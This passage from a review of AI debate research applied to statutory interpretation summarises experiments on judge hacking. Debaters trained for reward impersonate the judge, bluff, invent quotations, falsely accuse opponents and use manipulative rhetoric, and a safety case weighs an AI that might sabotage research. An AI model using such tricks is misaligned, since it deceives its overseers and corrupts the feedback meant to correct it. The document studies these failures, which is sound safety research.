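When discussions did help, it was often because one copy noticed something the others had missed. On one question, a model answering alone read the main clause of an article but overlooked an exception in all three attempts. In the discussion, the first copy pointed out the exception and the others accepted it. A critic could do the same for a judge, who could check the claim by reading the article.

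Longer discussions made the answers worse. One question asked whether a creditor who holds land as security pays the costs of managing it "unless the contract provides otherwise". In the first round, all three copies correctly answered yes. In the second, one objected that Article 357 contains no such exception, and the other two changed their answers. The objection described Article 357 accurately, although Nguyen and colleagues treat it as spurious, so the official answer must depend on law outside that article. Even when a question has an answer key, the right reading can depend on how much of the law one is supposed to consult.

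Every method failed on between 17% and 24% of the questions. Most of these questions required legal knowledge that was not in the supplied articles, and none of the copies could provide it because they all came from the same model.

Other researchers use real court decisions as the key. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debate-Feedback*, had GPT-4o predict whether the plaintiff or the defendant had won a past case. Their system is closer to AI safety via debate, because two models argue opposing sides and a separate model decides. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time alone, 66% after hearing the arguments, and 67% when another model, trained on the outcomes of earlier cases, also rated how reliable each argument was. The researchers added this rating partly because simple debates sometimes made the predictions worse, which they attribute to the subjective side of legal decisions.

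These scores measure whether a system agrees with the court, which may itself have been wrong. A collection of past decisions would include all nine appeals court rulings from before *Watson*, which split five to four on whether accepting a gun in exchange for drugs was "using" it. A system could match all nine by learning which court had decided each case, but it would then give opposite answers to the same legal question. Five of the nine labels would also record a reading that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected in *Watson*.

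This kind of agreement can help a lawyer predict rulings, but it is a weaker basis for training a model to interpret statutes, because the model would also learn to repeat a court's mistakes.

### What the judge in *Smith* could check

The judge in a debate about *Smith* can read the same statute as the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when there was no information gap. Elasky and colleagues found gains in that condition, but the critics in their experiments could point to an input that made a program fail or a square that broke a puzzle's rule. The judge in the *Smith* debate can check what § 924(d) says, but she cannot check in the same way whether Congress gave "use" the same meaning in both places.

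But lawyers rely on precedents and the records that legislators left when they drafted a law, as well as on the disputed words. Few judges in an AI debate could read hundreds of precedents or all of those records, so the debaters can again know things the judge doesn't. A debater could then help by producing the precedent or record that contradicts an opponent. The verified quotations that Khan and colleagues used would work well here, because a program can check whether a passage appears in a published opinion.

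But quotations were more useful in the story experiments than they can be in disputes over legal texts. A single sentence from a story may show why a character left the ship. A quotation from a precedent shows what a court wrote, but the judge still has to decide whether the earlier case resembles the current one and how much it should count. The stories were also short, at roughly 8,000 tokens (word fragments), and Khan and colleagues did not know whether their results would hold for much larger bodies of evidence. With hundreds of cases to choose from, both debaters may find accurate quotations that support them.

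Before relying on debate for such questions, an experimenter could check whether the two conditions from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* hold. She could partly check the second without an answer key by reading the judge's reasoning to see whether it had looked up § 924(d) or merely repeated what a debater said about it. The first condition is that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and to test it she has to know which answers are right. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring this on the kind of question for which someone plans to use debate, but nobody can do that for contested readings.

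She could instead measure it on questions about the Japanese Civil Code and assume that a critic with an advantage there would also have one in *Smith*. But those questions reward a critic for noticing an exception that the judge has overlooked. In *Smith*, both sides had noticed § 924(d). A critic might be excellent at finding such provisions but no better than the judge at deciding what follows from them.

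## Debaters that exploit the judge's weaknesses

In most of the experiments with an answer key, the debaters stayed the same throughout, but training changes debaters. Rewarding a debater for winning reinforces whatever made the judge choose it, whether that was a sound objection, a longer speech or a confident tone. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

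### What a win teaches

A judge's random mistakes do little lasting harm in training, because they favor no style of argument and roughly average out over thousands of debates. But a debater can learn to cause systematic mistakes. Suppose an honest debater wins 70% of the time, and ending each speech with a confident summary would raise that to 75%. Training will teach it to add the summary, even if the summary contains no new argument.

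The opponent is supposed to prevent this. It can tell the judge that the summary adds nothing, or learn to write one too, so that neither side gains. In the second case the judge has more to read but no more evidence, and her verdict may depend less on who is right. Some tricks give one side an advantage because the debaters have different roles. For example, a critic who speaks last can make an accusation that nobody has a chance to answer.

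### Training a critic against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens to debaters and judge during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in an American high-school mathematics competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not update during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

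The larger model wrote solutions as the solver and critiqued them as the critic. The judge read a solution and its critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another with rewards taken directly from the answer key. When the judge supplied the rewards, they used the key only for measurement.

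Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, which it did in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete and in nearly all cases by 60%. It also learned to sound authoritative and to declare problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

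With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly steady for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. As with macro-F1, a judge who approves almost everything scores low.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
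|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic's 2.1-point gain is about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain is modest and comes from three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the key. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see the peak, so she doesn't know when to stop training. She would see only the rewards, which would have made the solver without a critic look more successful.

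Training did not make the critic honest, even though its instructions in most runs described it as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training, but it received no reward for doing so, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which helped the judge, but also to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. In *Smith*, however, the dispute is about an ambiguous word, so a judge could not dismiss such a complaint as a quibble.

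All of this depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote ever longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though at 150 the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They acknowledge that a short limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error. This would be a bigger problem in law than in arithmetic, because a critic can identify a wrong sum in one line but would struggle to explain in 150 words why § 924(d) does or doesn't settle the meaning of "uses".

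Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with one critique, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations instead of arguing well.

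The earlier finding was that a useful critic must be better than the judge at recognising right answers, but a further experiment shows that a critic can recognise the right answer and still fail to get it across. This time Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the answer key. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant to changing its first assessment.

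Tricks learned on one problem also carry over easily to others. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver without a critic learned to please the judge sooner. This skill transferred to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while the mathematics varies. If so, a debater trained on questions with known answers might use the same tricks when it argues about a statute.

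### A more accurate solver and a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics before a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the judge got worse. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

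A solver could improve even as the judge became increasingly wrong about its answers, because the reward only has to be somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a solver still does best by being right. A developer who gives users only the solver's answers might accept a dishonest critic under these conditions. But she would need some reason to think the judge was still more likely to accept the better answer, and in these experiments that reason came from an answer key.

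Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results to the difficulty of the task. In the concurrent experiment, the model had nearly mastered the problems before training, and judging them was also easy. They think this is why the researchers in that experiment handicapped the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used problems that left the solver and the critic more to learn. They also used more capable models and updated all of the model's weights. Because the experiments differed in so many ways, we can't tell from this comparison which difference protected the judge.

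### Manipulative rhetoric in detective stories

A detective story leaves much more room for rival interpretations than a mathematics problem does. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four short mysteries. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use all the facts in the story but could not invent new ones. Each side described the scene, argued its case and then replied to the other.

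Liu and colleagues rewrote some of the speeches to use one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear first
- logical fallacies, such as presenting two options as if there were no others
- professional-sounding jargon
- greater length

The side accusing the culprit used each technique in some debates, and the other side used it in others. The opponent's speeches were left unchanged. There were 64 manipulated debates and four ordinary ones. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

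The rhetorical techniques shifted choices toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues calculate this figure as half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used a technique and how often they chose it when its opponent did. The full difference was therefore about 17 points.

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but too few people saw each technique to distinguish these effects from chance. The estimate for length may also reflect more than length, because the longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason that might sway a sensible judge.

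Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on judges. They showed each one to six language models acting as judges and kept it only if the technique moved at least one model toward the side using it and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already worked on a model. It is a poor estimate of what an ordinary debater would gain, but training also selects speeches because they move a judge. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use and did not test whether debaters would discover them in training, though the mathematics experiments suggest they might.

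Speaking order also seemed to matter. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about six times in ten either way. But there were only four stories, and the order was fixed within each, so some of this may reflect how guilty the particular suspects looked.

Some people who noticed the rhetoric may have resisted it. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people identified the side after choosing a suspect, and those who had rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Among those who explained their choices, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

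This experiment comes closer to a dispute over a text than the others with an answer key. The evidence is fixed, both debaters have all of it, and they disagree about what it means. O'Connor and Scalia were in the same position with § 924(d). But the people judging the experiment's debates had not read the story, so they depended on the debaters for the facts, while a judge in *Smith* can read the statute. A mystery's author has also chosen a culprit, whom a reader may identify by studying the physical evidence, but there may be no such answer in *Smith*.

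Liu and colleagues could have measured the shift toward the manipulated side without knowing who the culprit was, by comparing the same debate with and without the rhetoric. But they needed to know the culprit to tell how often people were right and which speeches accused an innocent person. Otherwise, they could not have ruled out that people were responding sensibly to better arguments.

### Steering a jury toward its worst question

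In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show theoretically that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They propose diverse juries as a possible remedy. When a debate breaks a claim into simpler ones, a debater who knows which of them the judge gets wrong can try to end the debate on one of those, as the liar did earlier with the number 91.

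A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how safe the debate is. Voudouris and colleagues argue that safety depends on her accuracy on the claims she judges worst, among those a debater could steer her toward. A judge who is right about 99 claims in 100 may be wrong in every debate if the debater can always steer her to the one she gets wrong.

The same point limits what a jury can do. The usual argument for juries is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out with its assumptions. If jurors choose between two answers, err independently, and are each more likely to be right than wrong, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and larger juries do better. The table applies the same arithmetic to a claim that most jurors get wrong.

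| Each juror's chance of being right | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

If a debater can steer the jury to a claim in the second row, adding jurors makes the verdict worse. A more diverse jury helps only if it leaves the debater fewer such claims to find, for example because jurors with different training misunderstand different things. In the panel experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion helped larger panels of different models but not panels of identical ones. Correlated errors can also reduce a jury's advantage over a single juror, or make it less accurate than one, even when each juror is usually right.

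Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements to defend, so they did not test juries against a debater searching for the jury's weaknesses. Someone with an answer key could run that test, but a dispute like *Smith* has no answer key, so nobody can say which row of the table the jurors belong in.

### How many errors can a deployment tolerate?

A developer might accept some judge hacking if the resulting mistakes did little damage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make this part of their argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, perhaps by reporting false results. The case depends on four claims:

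1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while the company is using it.
4. The setting in which the company uses it can tolerate some errors.

Judge hacking threatens the second claim, that a system good at debate is mostly honest, because a system can become good at debate by learning what fools the judge. "Mostly" leaves room for some errors, and the fourth claim is that the setting where the system is used can tolerate them. That is plausible for much ordinary research, where a colleague can repeat an experiment and one false result will rarely cause a disaster before somebody notices it. Continued training can then correct the system.

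A binding interpretation of a statute is a harder case. If the Supreme Court misread the statute in *Smith*, as Ginsburg thought, the error affected every later defendant who offered a gun for drugs, and nobody could repeat the case like an experiment to check the result.

Courts also make mistakes, though litigants can appeal and Congress can change a statute when it dislikes a court's reading. If AI debates produced fewer errors than courts do, refusing to use them would be hard to justify. But that comparison requires counting errors in contested readings, and there is no agreed way to do so. Mistakes caused by judge hacking would also tend to favour whichever side could produce the longer or more confident argument, and an appeal to a similar judge might repeat them.

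The answer also depends on who acts on the debate's verdict. A lawyer can ignore a debate she finds unconvincing, but if a court adopted a winning reading that was wrong, the error would become a rule for later cases.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to manage possible harms throughout a system's life, which the paper argues AI researchers too rarely do. For legal interpretation, that would mean deciding who could reopen a reading, and on what grounds, before anyone relied on it.

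### A stronger judge or a fixed critic

An obvious remedy is to use a judge that is harder to fool. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school math problems, with frozen models as judges and no critic. When a 3-billion-parameter judge supplied the rewards, its approval of the smallest solver's answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the solver's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, approval rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy was still 33% at the end.

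Even the larger judge accepted about half of the wrong answers this solver produced late in training. In a run with a somewhat larger solver, the judge approved a solution that correctly worked out the numbers 5, 8 and 28 but incorrectly added them to get 31. Across twelve pairings of solver and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less. Wang cautions that twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's own skill from that of the gap between judge and solver.

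A stronger judge helps when one is available, but debate was developed for cases where the debaters are more capable than any judge researchers trust. Contested readings also make it harder to identify a stronger judge, because Wang needed an answer key to rank the judges and contested readings don't have one.

Another option is to keep the critic fixed, so that it cannot learn the judge's weaknesses. The evidence is mixed. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. They also cite an experiment that selected the best of many generated arguments instead of training the models. Critiques improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic as well added little. With a fixed critic, the solver could still learn which objections the critic never makes.

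### Rules about what debaters may say

Courts have long worried that a persuasive argument might mislead the people deciding a case. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a court to exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its value. Developers could apply similar rules to AI debate by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or by removing those arguments before the judge sees them. The word limit in the mathematics experiments was a crude rule of this kind.

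Some rules would be easy to enforce. A program can reject a speech that is too long or contains a quotation that doesn't match its source. A filter could probably also catch a debater pretending to be the judge. These rules address several of the tricks that appeared in training without requiring anyone to decide which debater is right.

A rule against misleading arguments is harder to enforce, because somebody has to recognise them. If another model does the screening, debaters in training will learn what gets past it, and the developer will have a second judge to protect from exploitation. Rule 403 also requires a court to weigh the danger of a piece of evidence against its value. A screener applying the same test would have to estimate how strongly an argument supports a reading, which is what the debaters are arguing about.

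The analogy with evidence law is also weaker for *Smith* than for a detective story. In an American jury trial, the jury decides what happened and the judge decides what the law means. Rules such as Rule 403 mainly keep misleading material about the facts from the jury, and were not designed to screen arguments about what a statute means. A screener might treat Scalia's question about using a cane as a distraction and remove it, since the statute concerns guns. Scalia would answer that the question was some of his best evidence of what people mean by "use", and that excluding it had helped O'Connor win.

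Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having judges work through a checklist before deciding. Judges would assess the evidence for each claim, the logic of the argument and the replies to objections. The checklist removes nothing from the debate, and it might direct judges toward the physical evidence that the more accurate participants mentioned.

An experimenter could test any of these rules on detective stories by checking whether more people found the culprit, but she could check only whether rhetoric swayed the judge less on *Smith*. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the judge was deciding better, since a judge who always chose the first speaker would not be swayed by rhetoric at all.

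## Experiments without an answer key

Nobody can mark a judge's verdict on *Smith* right or wrong without taking a side in the case. But an experimenter can test what would change the verdict. She can run the debate again with Scalia's advocate speaking first, or give O'Connor's side to a weaker advocate, and see whether the same reading wins.

### What an experimenter can still measure

Four measurements need no answer key:

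- whether the judge reaches the same verdict when it gets the same question again, perhaps in different words
- whether the verdict depends on who speaks first
- how far the verdict depends on which advocate argues a side, which is the judge's persuadability
- whether the judge and legal experts prefer the same arguments

Speaking order doesn't affect what a statute means, so a judge whose verdict changes with the order is making a mistake. Persuadability is harder to interpret, because a judge should be persuaded by a better legal argument. Agreement with experts is informative only if the experts agree with each other.

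The first three measurements can show that a verdict depends on something it shouldn't, but a judge can pass all three and still be wrong. For example, a judge that ruled for the defendant in every criminal case would be useless, but it would never contradict itself, and neither the speaking order nor the advocates would affect its verdicts.

If the question has a right answer, contradictory verdicts show that the judge is sometimes wrong. Suppose a judge hears the same case twenty times and rules for one party fourteen times and for the other six times. Either six or fourteen of those verdicts are wrong. If it rules the same way all twenty times, either none or all of the verdicts are wrong, and its consistency doesn't indicate which.

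### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, ran this test on 500 US federal appeals court cases in which one judge on the panel dissented. A model summarised each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the models under test had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked three models which party should win, sending each model the identical text twenty times with its settings adjusted to remove as much randomness as possible.

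A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its twenty answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The definition is also strict, and on many of the questions where GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were unstable, only one or two answers differed.

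A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models upheld the restriction or struck it down according to whether they found that it met this standard. A lawyer who read only one of the answers would have had no reason to suspect that another run would reach the opposite conclusion.

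Instability in a model's answers reflects the model more than how close the legal question is, because the three models mostly gave unstable answers to different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also compared the models' answers with the courts' decisions. The models agreed with the courts 46% to 54% of the time, and with each other 70% to 79% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the short summary may have tilted each case one way, while the court had the full record, or that the models may answer alike because they were trained alike. Either way, agreement among several models is weak evidence that they have found the better answer.

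*Prompting from the bench* (2025) raises another difficulty with using these cases to study interpretation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked who should win a whole case, which can involve many issues, and nothing indicates that they chose cases about the meaning of words. Appeal judges can split over facts, procedure or how to balance two interests, so a split decision may not involve a question like the one in *Smith*, which was whether one verb covered one act.

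### Arguing for what a model believes

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) treated a model's consistency as a sign of belief. They began with 300 questions that have no answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Others asked for opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question to four models five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any where a model changed its answer, which left 145.

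The four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then debated each other before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one part of the experiment, a model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote each description so that the judge's views conflicted with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might read that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes.

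All four models often switched to the side that the described judge would favour, but rarely switched when they read no description. They were told to convince the judge, so switching was a reasonable way to follow their instructions. But the real judge never saw the description and was told to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that models try to please a judge, but does not show whether this persuades the judge.

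This would be a problem for the original design of AI debate, which lets debaters choose their own answers. If both debaters in *Smith* knew that the judge admired Scalia, both might defend his reading, and the judge would hear no case for O'Connor's. Assigning sides prevents this, but then at least one debater may have to argue for a reading it does not believe.

Carro and colleagues also had every model argue both sides of every question against each of the others, in three speeches of about 200 words. They used the results to calculate two chess-style ratings for each model, one for debates in which it argued for its belief and one for debates in which it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, in consultancy as well as in debate.

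Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They define lying as defending something one believes to be false, so a debater can lie while saying something true. They acknowledge that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer may therefore defend it as well as an opponent defends the right one.

*Smith* shows that a model can sincerely believe a reading for reasons other than its truth. Courts have treated O'Connor's reading as the law since 1993, so a model trained on legal texts might well believe it. In a debate between two copies of that model, the copy defending O'Connor's reading would have the advantage of arguing for what it believes. If Scalia had won two more votes, the texts written since would presumably favour his reading, and the other copy would have the advantage, even though the words of the statute and the arguments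 about them would be the same.

Sincerity may not explain the result. Many of the questions were lopsided. One asked whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A model that argues against taking the bribe is defending its own belief, but also the answer that the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, would probably have given without hearing any debate. In repeated debates on the same question, the debate judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that its own beliefs played a substantial part in this, though they did not measure them. If the debate judge usually shared the debaters' beliefs, the sincere side would have won more often even if sincerity had no effect on how well anyone argued.

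Another finding by Carro and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked a different model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that these arguments were more elaborate, as human lies often are, but they are unsure whether the comparison with people holds. Yet debaters lost more often when they argued against their beliefs. A judge that decided mainly on clarity, relevance and evidence should have favored those arguments, unless it judged those qualities very differently from GPT-5-chat.

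The experimenters could have tested the explanation by finding questions where the judge disagreed with the debaters. If the sincere side still won more often on those questions, sincerity would be a more plausible cause.

### A score for persuadability

A court has to be open to persuasion, because a judge who decides before hearing the parties is unfair. So is a judge who sides with whoever hired the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where AI judges fall between these extremes.

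Suttle and Lillis used fifteen cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They took the American cases from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection and summarised the others in the same way. Four models served as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose these models because preliminary tests suggested that some were much more persuasive than others. Each advocate wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, making 1,200 in total.

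In each trial, a judge read the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. There were no rebuttals. Suttle and Lillis randomized which advocate argued for which party, and in what order. They tested twenty judges, counting the same model with more or less reasoning as two judges. Every judge decided the same 1,200 pairings, for a total of 24,000 trials.

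If the advocates made no difference, each would win about half the time, because each argued for either party equally often. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as the departure from that half:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o argue 100 trials before the same judge and GPT-5.1 wins 75, then p₂ = |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25, the gap between 75% and 50%. The score is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

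Suttle and Lillis calculate a judge's overall score by adding up the winning margins for all six pairs of advocates and dividing by twice the total number of trials. If each pair meets 100 times and the margins are 50, 30, 20, 10, 10 and 0, the overall score is 120 / 1,200, or 0.10. In the experiment, overall scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the better advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge.

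The gap between the strongest and weakest advocates was larger. The strongest won 63% of the time before one judge and over 90% before another. GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest and GPT-4o the weakest. These scores depend on which advocates are included, so adding a very poor one would make every judge look more persuadable.

AI debate usually sets two copies of the same model against each other, which removes this kind of mismatch within a single debate. The scores still matter for training, because DeepSeek-chat, the judge at the top of the range, would strongly reward a debater that wrote like GPT-4o for writing like GPT-5.1 instead. Whether that change would be an improvement depends on why GPT-5.1 wins.

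### Two ways to resist a good advocate

Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge can get a low score for a good reason or a bad one. It may have worked out its own view of the case, so that good advocacy for the other side rarely moves it. Or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one, and decide more or less at random.

Suppose a judge follows its own view in 60% of trials and sides with the better advocate in the other 40%. The better advocate happens to argue for the judge's favoured side in half of that 60%, and so wins 30% + 40% = 70% of all trials. If a second judge tosses a coin in the 60% instead of following its own view, the better advocate still wins 70%. Both judges have a persuadability of 0.20.

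Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to tell such judges apart. In the first, they repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. In the second, a test of one-sided persuasion, a judge decided a case without hearing any arguments and then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. In one version the judge saw only the argument, and in another it also saw its earlier answer. The table gives the results for seven of the twenty judges.

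| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate over the weakest | Verdict changed with the order | Answer changed by a one-sided argument | Same, with earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% | 92% |
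| GPT-5-nano | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The first column comes from trials in which the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the later tests. The first three judges and Qwen3-32B used their higher reasoning settings, while GPT-5-nano used its lowest.

GPT-5.1 and Magistral Small look equally persuadable in the first column, but the other columns suggest different reasons. When given a one-sided argument, GPT-5.1 usually kept its answer, while Magistral Small nearly always gave way. The order of the arguments changed about one in six of GPT-5.1's verdicts and more than a third of Magistral Small's. GPT-5-nano had the lowest persuadability of all twenty judges, yet reversing the order changed 58% of its verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss.

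DeepSeek-chat behaved differently. It was no more sensitive to order than GPT-5.1, so it was not deciding at random. It could apparently identify the more persuasive argument, and it nearly always sided with the advocate who had written it.

Suttle and Lillis also checked whether each judge reliably favoured one party in a case, whichever advocate was arguing. When advocates saw only the facts and legal question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher reasoning setting did so in thirteen of the fifteen cases, compared with eight for GPT-5-nano. This would be expected if the larger model had views of its own, but across all twenty judges, larger models were only somewhat more likely to have such preferences.

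A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the effect of speaking order has to be measured against a baseline. Suttle and Lillis used each judge's consistency when it decided the cases without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical requests would produce different answers at most about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). Reversing the order changed clearly more of its verdicts, 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical requests could differ up to 15% of the time. Reversing the order changed only 11% of its verdicts, and those changes may have had nothing to do with the order. A better baseline would come from repeating the whole prompt, with the arguments included and in the same order.

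If these cases have right answers, the reversals also set a minimum error rate, because when a judge reaches opposite verdicts on the same arguments, one verdict is wrong. GPT-5-nano must therefore have been wrong in at least 29% of the trials in this test. The minimum for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less than 6%, but that isn't evidence that it was right in the rest.

The favoured speaking position varies, so experimenters can't apply the same correction to every debate. Of the twenty judges, two reliably favoured the first position and five the second. Carro and colleagues found that their judge favoured the second speaker when that debater could answer the first speech of each round. In the detective-story debates, people seemed to favour the first speaker. The safest course is to run every debate in both orders and distrust any verdict that changes with the order.

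The one-sided test resembles a lawyer pushing back on a chatbot's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when it saw only the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when it also saw its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, because an argument that follows the model's earlier answer looks like a user's objection. They think that hearing both sides largely removes this pressure, since there is no single user to agree with. This favours debate over consultancy, and showing it doesn't require an answer key.

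### Legal substance or good writing

A judge should side with GPT-5.1 if that model finds legal points that GPT-4o misses. But GPT-5.1 could also win by writing more fluently, and then the judge would be rewarding style. Manipulative rhetoric has already swayed people in the detective-story debates. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to tell whether GPT-5.1 won on its legal points or on its style.

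In half of the main trials, the advocates received a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. If weaker advocates lose because they miss the best points, the summary should narrow the gap. The gap narrowed for fourteen of the twenty judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

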